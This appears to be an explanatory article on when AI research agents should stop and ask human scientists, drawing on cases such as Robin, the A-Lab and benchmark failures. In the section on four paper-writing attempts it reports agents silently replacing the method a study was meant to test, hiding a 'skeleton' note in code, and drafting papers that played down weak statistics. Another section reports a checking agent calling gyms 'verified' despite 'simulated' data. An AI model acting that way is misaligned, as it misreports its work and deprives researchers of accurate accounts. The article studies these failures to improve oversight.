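# When a research agent should stop and ask a human scientist

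## What does it mean for a research agent to stop and ask?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several linked steps of scientific work, using tools, code or laboratory equipment. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems and lists the steps they combine: reading the literature, forming hypotheses, planning and running experiments, and analysing the data, with each new result used in the next plan. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

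Unlike a chatbot, a research agent may act on a wrong answer before a person can reject it, for example by choosing an experiment or starting a furnace, and later steps then rest on the mistake. It should therefore sometimes escalate, which means stopping to hand a question or decision to a human scientist. Escalating at every step would save nobody any work, but an agent that never escalates produces results of unknown quality. Harvard's Kempner Institute, in its handbook page *Agentic AI in Research*, advises scientists to treat the output of fully autonomous runs as "leads to verify, not findings to report".

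### One investigation from start to finish

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent of the same name, developed at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed treating the disease by improving phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf and digest debris, in a layer of cells at the back of the eye. Only one of the hundreds of papers in its searches reported that a compound called Y-27632 had this effect on sluggish cells from human donors. From that claim, Robin hypothesised that Y-27632 would improve phagocytosis in a laboratory test and might therefore help patients.

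In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), human scientists did the bench work. They treated cells with the compound Y-27632, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow cell by cell. Finch, the part of Robin that analyses data, then wrote code to discard debris, clumps and dead cells (called gating) and compared the remaining cells with untreated ones. Y-27632 worked, and Robin used the result to propose more drugs. The scientists tested ten of them, and Finch's analysis ranked ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already in use in Japan, above Y-27632.

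That conclusion is less certain than it looks, even though no program crashed at any point. Finch calculated that ripasudil raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. Both figures show an increase, but they differ by a factor of more than four. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one difference in method, a correction for background signal that they call minimal, so the gap probably comes from the gating or from how each analysis computed the ratio. The scientists had also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632 (100 micromolar against 20), and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need further doses and longer incubation.

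### Five reasons to stop

An agent in Robin's position could have cause to stop at almost any step, for quite different reasons:

- The instructions are unclear. Robin's users can start an analysis with a prompt as short as "flow cytometry" (the name of the cell-by-cell measurement), which may leave open what to compare with what. A gap, ambiguity or contradiction that the agent cannot resolve without asking is a blocker.
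- An action needs permission. Using up the last of a sample, or sending confidential data to an outside service, may be somebody else's decision.
- Equipment has failed, and the next step cannot physically happen.
- The evidence is too weak for the next step. The ripasudil result was good enough to justify another experiment. It would not justify telling a clinic that ripasudil is the stronger drug.
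- The candidate explanations all fit badly. The agent has compared several and picked the best, but the true one was never among them. This is an inadequate hypothesis set.

Asking for permission differs from other kinds of asking because it has little to do with doubt; an agent could be certain and right and still need permission. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* draws on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify, safeguard and keep under human control. It starts from the premise that a scientist who delegates a task stays responsible for how the work gets done. If so, making an agent more accurate doesn't remove the need for permission, although the stakes can change how often the agent needs it. The Kempner Institute accordingly advises researchers to review consequential actions and reserve fuller autonomy for narrow, low-stakes tasks.

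### Why a jammed rack is the easy case

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is a robotic laboratory that mixes and heats powders to make new inorganic materials, then identifies the products by X-ray diffraction. According to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023), it can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human. It runs through the night. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work halts and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem.

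*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes how the lab's control software handles such faults. When a device fails, the code running the task raises an exception, the standard error signal in the programming language Python. A handling routine may try again. If a person has to act, the software sends a notification with a short message and a list of options. The operator picks one and does any physical work it requires, and then the program continues. The lab's developers write the messages in advance, so the operator doesn't need to know much about the laboratory.

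At the A-Lab, 4.7% of 2,658 diffraction tasks hit an exception, but only 1.2% hit one that ended the task. For 403 heating tasks, the figures were 5.0% and 4.2%. The developers had written eleven handling routines for diffraction and two for heating, which explains much of the difference. More engineering should therefore reduce how often someone has to wake up to deal with a fault. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, has announced a demonstration in which its equipment recovered from errors without user involvement. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is consistent with the A-Lab's figures.

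A wrong interpretation doesn't trigger any of this error handling. If the diffractometer returns a clean pattern, the control software treats the task as complete. If the analysis then matches that pattern to the wrong crystal structure, no code raises an exception, nobody is alerted, and the next experiment starts from the error. Outside researchers disputed materials that the A-Lab reported in 2023, and a correction to the paper followed. Someone therefore has to build a separate alarm for weak evidence and explanations that fit the data badly.

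Building an agent that stops when it should is hard because the agent can settle on a wrong explanation before the data reveal the error. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, gave a program a small library of standard models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug, then tested it on three cases whose true mechanism the library could not represent. In the early rounds, the program settled on one of its models in all three cases. As more data came in, the mismatch between the best model's predictions and the observations rose past a preset limit, and the program withdrew all three identifications. In a fourth case, where the library did contain the right mechanism, the identification stood.

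Shah and Kartik also tracked a more usual warning sign, the spread in the best model's own predictions. It stayed low in all four cases. A wrong model can still make tight predictions, so an agent that checks only its confidence in the best model will miss this kind of failure. Four cases is a small test, and the result depends on the limit chosen. The program rejected all three wrong identifications at 0.25 but would have kept them all at 0.35.

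### Asking for a fact and asking for a judgement

Scientists already know the answers to some of the questions an agent could ask. 张 (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that a Stanford geneticist gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the geneticist corrected this, the analysis found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells. The geneticist had to catch the omission, but could have answered a question about the column quickly and reliably if Kosmos had asked.

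Such gaps will probably be common. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the texts used to train language models leave out much of the tacit know-how of laboratory practice, along with knowledge of what failed. People in the laboratory often have this knowledge, and the natural way for an agent to get it is to ask them.

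When an agent asks for scientific judgement, the person may not know the answer either. Ghareeb and colleagues note that gating choices vary between human scientists and can change the final conclusion. They also asked experts to choose between pairs of Robin's drug hypotheses. When experts saw the same pair again, they picked the same hypothesis only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The language model that ranked hypotheses for Robin repeated its choice 88% of the time, though consistency doesn't show that its choices were right. An agent that escalates such a question gets an opinion, perhaps a well-informed one, and should not record it as settled fact.

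Some designs send exactly such questions to people. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that decides after each research cycle whether to continue or pause for human feedback, and one ground for pausing is that the suggested next steps lead in incompatible directions, so that someone has to make a strategic choice. (In its fully autonomous mode the system runs for up to 20 cycles by default without these pauses.)

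An agent needs to provide more supporting material when it asks for a judgement than when it asks for a fact. It can ask "Which column marks the DNA region?" in one line. But to judge whether 7.5-fold is believable, a scientist needs the gating plots, the controls and preferably a rival analysis. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) offers some evidence that such material helps. In that system, scientists can select, refine or replace hypotheses between rounds, and separate audit agents trace claims back through the saved records and rerun analyses. Scientists working with the audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing the work by hand. This ratio doesn't measure how many errors both groups missed, but it suggests that experts can contribute much more with such material than when they are only asked "Does this look right?"

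### The agent's four options

At any point the agent can continue, check or measure more, escalate, or report that no conclusion is warranted. Take the ripasudil result again.

Continuing would mean accepting the 7.5-fold figure and planning the next study around it. Checking could be as simple as repeating the analysis, since Robin can launch ten separate Finch runs on the same data and look for a consensus. That guards against a fluke in one run, but not against a mistake that all ten share. Measuring more would mean testing both drugs at matching doses, which takes laboratory time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A biomedical agent might therefore ask a colleague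 about a doubt that a mathematical agent could check on its own.

The agent could escalate by sending a scientist the plots and asking about the gating. It could instead write that ripasudil appears to increase phagocytosis, but that the data do not establish by how much, or whether it is more effective than Y-27632 at equal doses. This report records what remains unknown and doesn't require a reply, so the agent can move on to other work.

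Shah and Kartik divide the decisions a little differently. Their program selects another experiment, declares the question resolved, or refuses to identify any model, and they treat refusal as a signal to stop and escalate. It seems better to separate stopping from escalating. Escalating is worthwhile when every candidate explanation fits badly, because a scientist may think of one that is missing from the list. But if the sample was contaminated and none is left, an expert can add very little, and the agent should report that it has no conclusion.

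### Counting answers, errors and abstentions

When an agent stops because it is unsure, we can measure how well it chooses when to stop. Suppose an agent assesses 100 claims from the literature, producing a verdict on each and an estimated probability that the verdict is right. It returns its verdicts on 80 claims and passes the other 20 claims to a scientist. Of the 80 verdicts, 4 turn out to be wrong.

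This is selective prediction, which means answering only the cases one is confident enough about and abstaining on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between making errors and rejecting cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases, here 4 of 80, or 5%. It excludes the 20 claims that went to the scientist.

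*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. A predictor *f* produces an answer for each case *x*, and a selector *g* decides whether to release it, with *g(x)* = 1 for answering and *g(x)* = 0 for abstaining. Then

coverage = P(*g(x)* = 1)

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f(x)*, *y*) | *g(x)* = 1]

where *y* is the truth and the loss ℓ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The selector is usually just a cut-off on some confidence score. For a research agent that cut-off is the escalation threshold, the estimated probability of being right below which the agent escalates.

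Moving the threshold trades coverage against selective risk. With a stricter threshold, the agent might answer only 50 of the 100 claims and get 1 wrong, for a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 2%. With no threshold, it would answer all 100, and if it got half of the 20 hard claims wrong, it would make 14 errors in total. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies this method to scientific reasoning, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 and plotting risk against coverage at each setting. The agent does not have to discard the predictions it withholds. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which deals with identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that they can be kept as low-confidence candidates for an expert to examine.

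A confidence threshold for asking the scientist works only as well as the probabilities it is applied to. Those probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the agent's average confidence across its 80 answers was 95%, we would expect 4 errors, which is how many it made. If its average confidence was 99%, we would expect fewer than one, so 4 errors would suggest overconfidence. But calibration is not enough by itself. An agent that gave all 100 claims the same 86% confidence and got 14 wrong would be perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold could pick out which claims to send to the scientist.

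## What has gone wrong when automated research carried on?

The best-documented case is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that sends equipment alerts to graduate students. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al.) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon argued that the lab had misidentified most of the compounds and that none was new. The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026.

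Several specialised programs, rather than a single language model, make the A-Lab's decisions. Together they do the work of a research agent.

### How the A-Lab decided what it had made

People chose the targets with the help of filtering software. According to the corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the researchers started from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. They kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable and that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard collection of known crystal structures. They then removed any composition that appeared in a reference handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would be stable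 in air, and the researchers picked targets from that list whose ingredients were easy to get.

For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it for eight minutes in an X-ray diffractometer.

X-rays scatter off the regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal and emerge strongly at certain angles, producing a series of peaks. These peaks help identify the crystal, but two different crystals can have nearly the same peaks, and a mixture shows the peaks of everything in it.

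The lab interpreted each pattern in two stages. First, a neural network identified the compounds present. It was trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements. The software ran 100 copies of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, and took the most common answer. The share of copies that gave this answer was the confidence score. Second, another program did a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal so that its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the product, the lab counted a success. Otherwise it tried the remaining recipes, then new ones proposed by an active-learning algorithm, which uses the results so far to choose the next experiment.

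Neither stage tested whether the list of candidates was complete. All 100 copies of the network had learned the same list, so even a unanimous vote would be no evidence against a compound missing from it. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement program on only eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. They rewarded it for a closer fit and penalised it for crashing the software or taking too many steps without improvement. They did not reward it for checking whether a different compound would fit equally well.

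Unlike an equipment fault, an uncertain identification did not pause the work. According to the supplement, the active-learning algorithm would continue, though "with reduced efficiency", even if the lab could not fully identify what it had made.

### What outside chemists found in the patterns

The first objections came from chemists on social media, according to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University publication. Chemistry World named Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, in its account of the early response. In March 2024, Palgrave and colleagues at University College London and Princeton published a full analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through 43 compounds: the original 41, plus two that the A-Lab team had obtained by stepping in and reheating samples themselves. Of these, 36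 counted as full successes in the A-Lab's own classification. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

- For 24 compounds, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and there was no evidence of the ordering.
- For 18, the fit to the diffraction pattern was so poor that it could not support the identification.
- For 8, the structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one.
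- For 3, the identification was right but the compound was already known.

Suppose a crystal has a set of positions that either magnesium or nickel can occupy. In an ordered crystal each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two metals are spread across all of them at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations need a specific atom at each position. So a compound that chemists have known for decades in disordered form can appear in the database as an ordered, "theoretical" one with no match in the ICSD.

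Five of the claimed compounds were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal. When the third metal is tin, the ordered and disordered forms have almost identical diffraction patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays about equally. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's data with the known disordered compound plus some tin oxide. Chemists had reported the disordered forms of all five in the 1980s. To catch the mistake, the lab needed a different measurement or someone to look up the known compounds, because repeating the diffraction analysis would not have exposed it.

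In another case, the diffraction pattern could show whether the crystal was ordered. For this target, an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, ordering would have raised one peak from 33% to 59% of the strongest peak's height, a difference the diffractometer should easily detect. The A-Lab's model of the ordered crystal predicted a much taller peak than the one in the data and left another peak almost entirely unexplained. Leeman and colleagues suggest that the sample was a mixture of known compounds.

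They had to recover the data by digitising the published graphs, and they do not claim that their alternative fits are definitive. Their general complaint is that the A-Lab looked for evidence that its target was present, when it should also have checked whether known compounds could account for the whole pattern.

### What the 2026 correction changed

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the A-Lab was right in 36 of its 40 reported successes and that the other four were inconclusive. They dropped one of the original 41 because they had included it in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the re-analysis after publication. The team also acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty, because by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

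The correction and the criticism conflict less than the numbers suggest. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produced either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. A disordered oxide from the 1980s can therefore be a success for Szymanski and colleagues and a failure to discover anything for Leeman and colleagues. Some disagreement about the fits does remain. The A-Lab team maintains that in all 36 confirmed cases, no satisfactory fit is possible without the target. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues scored.)

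The lab's error rate therefore depends on which claim we score. For the claim that a sample contains the target, ordered or not, the team's re-analysis implies that at most 4 of 40 answers were wrong, a selective risk of no more than 10%. Leeman and colleagues would put the error rate at 100% for the claim that the material is new to science, and the correction gives no alternative figure. The A-Lab's confidence score concerned only which compounds were in the sample, so an escalation threshold on that score could not have caught errors about novelty, however well calibrated the score was.

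It would have helped most to ask a crystallographer, before the experiments began, whether a disordered version of any of the targets already existed. There were fewer than 60 compounds to check, and a crystallographer with access to the ICSD could have answered much of the question by searching it. The supplement now includes a table of earlier reports on the same or closely related materials, which covers many of the targets.

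But the A-Lab also shows that reaching a person isn't enough. When the automated refinement fitted badly, researchers analysed the pattern by hand, which was in effect an escalation. If they suspected disorder, they refitted the data with a disordered version of the target, which improved the fit, and counted the result as a success. Leeman and colleagues found that in most such cases the disordered version was already in the ICSD.

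One example is an oxide of magnesium and nickel, which the team obtained by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's product. The predicted ordered structure should have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the data had none. The researchers noticed the mismatch, treated it as a fitting problem, and fitted a disordered structure instead. Leeman and colleagues identify the material as a member of a well-studied series of magnesium–nickel oxides. A message that says only that the fit is poor encourages people to look for a better fit, whereas one that also listed the known compounds of those elements might have led someone to ask whether the material was new.

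People also defined "new" and put "novel" in the paper's title. The A-Lab is good evidence that automated identification can miss a known alternative, but the software and its supervisors produced the published claim together.

### Plausible mistakes in drug research

Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, reports a much smaller error. An AI chemistry agent made a mistake on an ordinary question, whether a particular molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (one that affects the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts), and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision. Known side effects are mostly documented, so checking with a pharmacologist or a second database could probably have settled the question easily before the agent relied on the answer.

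*TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of AI agents on preclinical pharmacology (drug research done before human trials), provides a larger collection of errors. Its developers reviewed 1,834 failed runs by hand. In most of them, the agent inspected the data and ran a plausible analysis but reached the wrong conclusion. Among the failures that reviewers could attribute to a scientific error, 71% involved method or "calibration". A calibration error here means choosing a cutoff that is too loose or too strict for the decision, and is unrelated to the agent's stated confidence.

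One task involved measurements of how strongly a compound bound to a panel of kinases, a family of enzymes. Eight kinases bound it strongly, with a clear gap between them and the rest, but models kept all 33 that showed any binding as candidates. Testing all 33 further would cost far more than testing the eight, and most of that money would go to weak leads.

In another task, the model had to identify the genes cells need to survive, using data from an experiment that disables genes with short RNA guides. Some guides match several places in the genome and can disable several similar genes at once. The model did not remove these guides before it scored the genes, so its list of essential genes was full of whole families of similar genes. In a third task, a single experiment had produced two sets of protein measurements, and the agent analysed the wrong set.

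A scientist who saw the 33 binding values on a plot could have pointed to the gap in seconds, but the agent needed a reason to show someone the plot. The benchmark's developers knew the list of 33 was wrong because they already had the right answer. They reviewed only failures, so the 71% describes the mix of errors, not how often agents make them.

### Four attempts to write a paper without people

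Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, set up a chain of six language-model agents to take four machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did most of the experimental work. Three of the four attempts failed. The agents left plans, code and logs that show much of the information they had when they went wrong.

One idea concerned AI players that learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The coding model kept installing an unmaintained version of the game's software. Even after being told to use an alternative, it would attribute unrelated errors to the new software and switch back. It also simplified the project to fit it into a single file. In one run, it left a note in the code describing the result as a quick skeleton of the plan, where only someone reading the code would find it.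 The model should have sent that note to the researchers before running anything.

The clearest missed opportunity to stop and ask a scientist came in an attempt to combine a learned model of an unpredictable environment with differentiable tree search, a planning method that looks ahead through branching sequences of actions. Experts whom Trehan and Chopra consulted beforehand had warned that the work would be technically difficult, and one had raised concerns about how much computing it would need. Training then completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code responded by replacing the tree search, which was the point of the study, with a faster, more standard method.

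At that point the agent had the original plan, the time limit and its proposed change to the plan. It could have asked, "The method you specified won't finish in the time available. Do you want to pay for more computing, try a smaller test or stop?" This question is about goals and budget, so better analysis could not have answered it. A separate evaluation agent later noticed the substitution. It also found that the new method and the method it was supposed to beat both scored almost perfectly in the chosen environment, so the experiment could not have shown a difference between them.

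The third attempt needed a working copy of Dreamer, an established system that learns by imagining the results of its actions, as a baseline. The agent rebuilt it in a different programming framework. When the images came out at 31 by 31 pixels, and then at 79 by 79, the agent kept changing the code until it got the required 64 by 64. But the code was also passing zeros in place of the real rewards, so the component that should have learned from rewards had nothing to learn. The program could still run, but its performance was 95% below established benchmarks. The agents went on to test the new idea against it anyway.

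The evaluation agent eventually gave the experiment a low rating for how closely it followed the plan, and the comparison was worthless. An automatic check of the baseline against its published score would have caught the problem before the main experiment, without taking up anyone's time. The agent would then have needed to ask a person only whether the idea was still worth the effort of repairing the baseline.

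The fourth idea did become a paper. The idea was to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training, by measuring how much the meaning of the model's answers varies. The method performed badly, and an agent responsible for revisions turned the project into a study of why it failed. That change was sensible, and a rule requiring the agent to stop after any negative result might have delayed it for little benefit. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper.

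Even so, the agents in this attempt did not flag degenerate outputs in the experiments, so people had to find them. The first drafts also played down weak statistics and other limitations until the researchers intervened. The one success therefore depended on human checks too, although Trehan and Chopra rated the AI's share of the design, experiments and writing at 95% or more.

Trehan and Chopra attribute some of the misplaced optimism to evaluating agents reading summary reports written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. The summaries emphasised good news, so a later agent could interpret a report reasonably and still be wrong about the experiment. Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators go back to the original data. The same would apply to a human scientist answering an agent's question, who may repeat the agent's mistake if given only its summary.

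Four ideas are too few to show how common these failures are, and Trehan and Chopra ran no controlled comparisons. The main models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so newer agents may well avoid some of the programming errors. The researchers also ended most failed experiments themselves, so the revision agent rarely had the chance to decide whether to stop.

### The errors that nobody found

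In most of these cases, the evidence against the result was already available. The ICSD listed the disordered compounds, the binding data had a visible gap, and Dreamer had a published score. The agents carried on because their procedures did not require them to check the result against that evidence and stop if the two disagreed. Outside chemists, a benchmark's reviewers or an evaluation agent reading the original plan often made the comparison later.

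This pattern may partly reflect how the cases came to light. An error is much easier to find when there is something to compare the result with. The A-Lab team published its diffraction patterns along with a remarkable claim, so other chemists had the data and a reason to check it. Benchmark developers know the right answers in advance. A routine analysis inside a company or university group usually has neither outside scrutiny nor a known answer, and if its result is wrong but plausible, the next study may use it.

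We therefore cannot use published failures to estimate how often automated research goes wrong, or what share of its errors a question would have prevented. They also leave out the many cases where an agent had similar doubts or warning signs, carried on, and was right. Without those cases, we can't tell how many unnecessary questions a scientist would have to answer for each error a more cautious agent avoided.

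## How does uncertainty build up along a chain of research steps?

In most of the failures above, an agent got one step wrong and then built on it. An agent that has some idea of how likely each step is to be right can estimate this risk as it goes.

### Four steps that are each probably right

Suppose an agent is investigating whether a compound slows the growth of some cells. It takes a dose from a published paper, removes faulty readings from a dataset, estimates the effect, and decides whether the compound caused it. The four steps are right with probability 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88, in each case given that all the earlier steps are right. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that the whole chain so far is right:

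| Step | Chance of being right, if the earlier steps are | Chance that every step so far is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the dose from a paper | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. Remove faulty readings | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| 3. Estimate the effect | 0.92 | 0.787 |
| 4. Decide what caused it | 0.88 | 0.692 |

Each step looks fairly safe, but there is a 31% chance that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose an agent asks a human when its confidence falls below 80%. It would never ask if it looked only at the current step, but it would stop after step 3 if it multiplied the probabilities that each step so far is correct.

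The difference between 0.88 and 0.692 at the last step is due to inherited uncertainty, which is the doubt that earlier steps add to the result of a step that relies on them. The agent can't remove it by working harder on the last step. Even if the agent were certain to get step 4 right, the probability that the whole chain is right would be only 0.787.

Now suppose a scientist verifies the dose and the cleaned dataset. Steps 1 and 2 are then certain, and the probability for the whole chain rises from 0.69 to 0.92 × 0.88 = 0.81. Verifying steps 3 and 4 instead would raise it slightly more, to 0.855, because those steps are less reliable. But if the dose is wrong, checking early lets the agent find out before it has done the rest of the work.

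(The conclusion itself may be somewhat likelier to be right than 0.692, because not every mistake changes the answer. A slightly wrong dose could still lead to the right verdict on the compound.)

### When the errors are connected

We could multiply the four figures because each one applied only if the earlier steps were right. But an agent that rates its steps separately might be 95% confident in step 1 and 90% confident in step 2, and we couldn't tell from those ratings whether the two steps would go wrong together.

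If the scores were perfectly calibrated, then out of 100 investigations like this one, five would have an error in step 1, ten in step 2, eight in step 3 and twelve in step 4. If no investigation has more than one error, 35 of them contain a mistake, and the chance that all four steps are right is 0.65. If the errors overlap as much as possible, all of them fall in the same twelve investigations, and the chance is 0.88. We can't narrow this range without knowing how the errors are related. Independent errors would give 0.692, which is near the low end.

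The benefit of having a scientist check early steps also becomes uncertain. Once the scientist has confirmed steps 1 and 2, the chance that steps 3 and 4 are also right could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1. It would be 1 if the later steps went wrong only because of earlier mistakes.

Overlapping errors therefore make the whole chain more likely to be right, but they also make agreement between steps much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent runs three analyses of one dataset to answer a yes-or-no question, and each analysis is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1 in 730.

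Suppose instead that half of that 10% comes from the dataset, because there is a 5% chance that someone mislabelled the samples in a way that makes every analysis give the wrong answer. Each analysis is still wrong 10% of the time. But when all three agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 6%, and further analyses of the same data can never bring it below 5%. If one repeat on independently collected data gave the same answer, the chance of error would fall to 0.7%, even if the repeat had its own 10% error rate.

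### What it takes for a check to break the chain

A later check can stop an error from spreading if it uses information that the error hasn't affected. In the case of the mislabelled samples, the agent could compare the dataset with the laboratory's original sample sheet. The agent then has to correct its mistaken belief and redo the work that relied on it.

Agents often fail to act on evidence of an earlier mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly to answer questions using web searches, files and code. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and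 in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

In 34 runs the agents responded to the problem, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but never completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem came back in another form. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to cause a visible failure, compared with 5 for invented facts, which is worrying for agents that interpret experimental data.

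Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often agents correct themselves successfully. Their labels came from a language model, and no human had checked a sample of them. Still, the pattern suggests that when a check fails, the agent should go back to the step where the false belief began instead of repeating the latest step.

### How a tentative finding becomes a firm premise

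Suppose in step 2 of the example, the agent is only 60% sure that one batch of readings is faulty. It leaves the batch out and writes in its notes, "Excluded batch 3 (faulty)". When it reads the notes in step 3, it has no reason to question this. Leaving the batch out may have been reasonable, but the agent no longer accounts for the 40% chance that the readings were fine.

An agent may weigh several options, but it usually passes on only the one it chose, without showing how uncertain the choice was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence laundering. In the paper's example, an agent picks one of three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query in both cases, and the step that handles the results gets no information about whether the choice was confident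 or a near tie.

Researchers tested whether extra information at the handoff would help predict a model's uncertainty. They used Qwen-1.5B, a small language model that answered questions by searching the web. They sampled 20 answers to each question and treated the model as uncertain if the answers varied a lot in meaning. They made the prediction from the final answer alone and from the answer plus one of three additions: a confidence score, a written description of the doubt, or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). Adding the activations worked best. This was a small test, and its measure of uncertainty would miss cases where the model gave the same wrong answer all 20 times.

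A human scientist also couldn't interpret activations. A note such as "Excluded batch 3, about 60% sure it is faulty; the effect disappears if we include it" would be more useful because it gives the confidence and, unlike a score alone, shows what depends on that judgment. Shi and colleagues recommend adding readable summaries wherever people need to inspect the work.

Shortening an agent's history seems to harm performance more generally. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave models artificial tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. As the tasks got longer, the models' success rate fell faster when they saw only recent history and a record of the current state than when they saw the full history. Mittal didn't test whether shortening the history removed doubts in particular.

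### UProp: separating a step's own doubt from inherited doubt

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, measure inherited uncertainty by asking how much an agent's current decision depends on decisions it could have made differently earlier. If *x* is the task and *y*ₜ is the decision at step *t*, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(*y*ₜ | *x*) = H(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) + I(*y*ₜ ; *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁ | *x*)

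H is entropy, a measure of how widely the possible decisions are spread. The first term on the right is the step's own uncertainty, which remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second term, mutual information, is the uncertainty inherited from those decisions, measured by how much knowing them reduces the spread.

For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to use dataset A or dataset B. With A it always concludes that a drug works, and with B it always concludes that the drug doesn't. Once the agent has picked a dataset, the conclusion is fixed, so the second step's own uncertainty is zero. But the conclusion inherits one bit of uncertainty from the first step, the maximum for two outcomes. A method that measured only the second step's uncertainty would report complete confidence.

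UProp estimates the two parts by sampling:

1. At the first step, it draws ten possible decisions from the model.
2. It picks one of them at random, carries it out, and draws ten possible decisions for the next step. It continues like this until the agent gives a final answer.
3. It calculates each step's own uncertainty from the probabilities that the model assigned to the ten samples.
4. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the samples at earlier steps differed from the ones it picked.
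5. It adds up both parts over the whole run, adjusts for the number of steps so that long runs don't automatically look worse, and averages over ten runs.

Step 4 is a shortcut. To measure the inherited part directly, UProp would have to follow every alternative, and ten options at each of five steps would make 100,000 paths. It instead follows ten paths and assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. It judges similarity by comparing the text of the decisions, which could be a serious weakness in research, because "include batch 3" and "exclude batch 3" are almost the same text but might lead to opposite conclusions.

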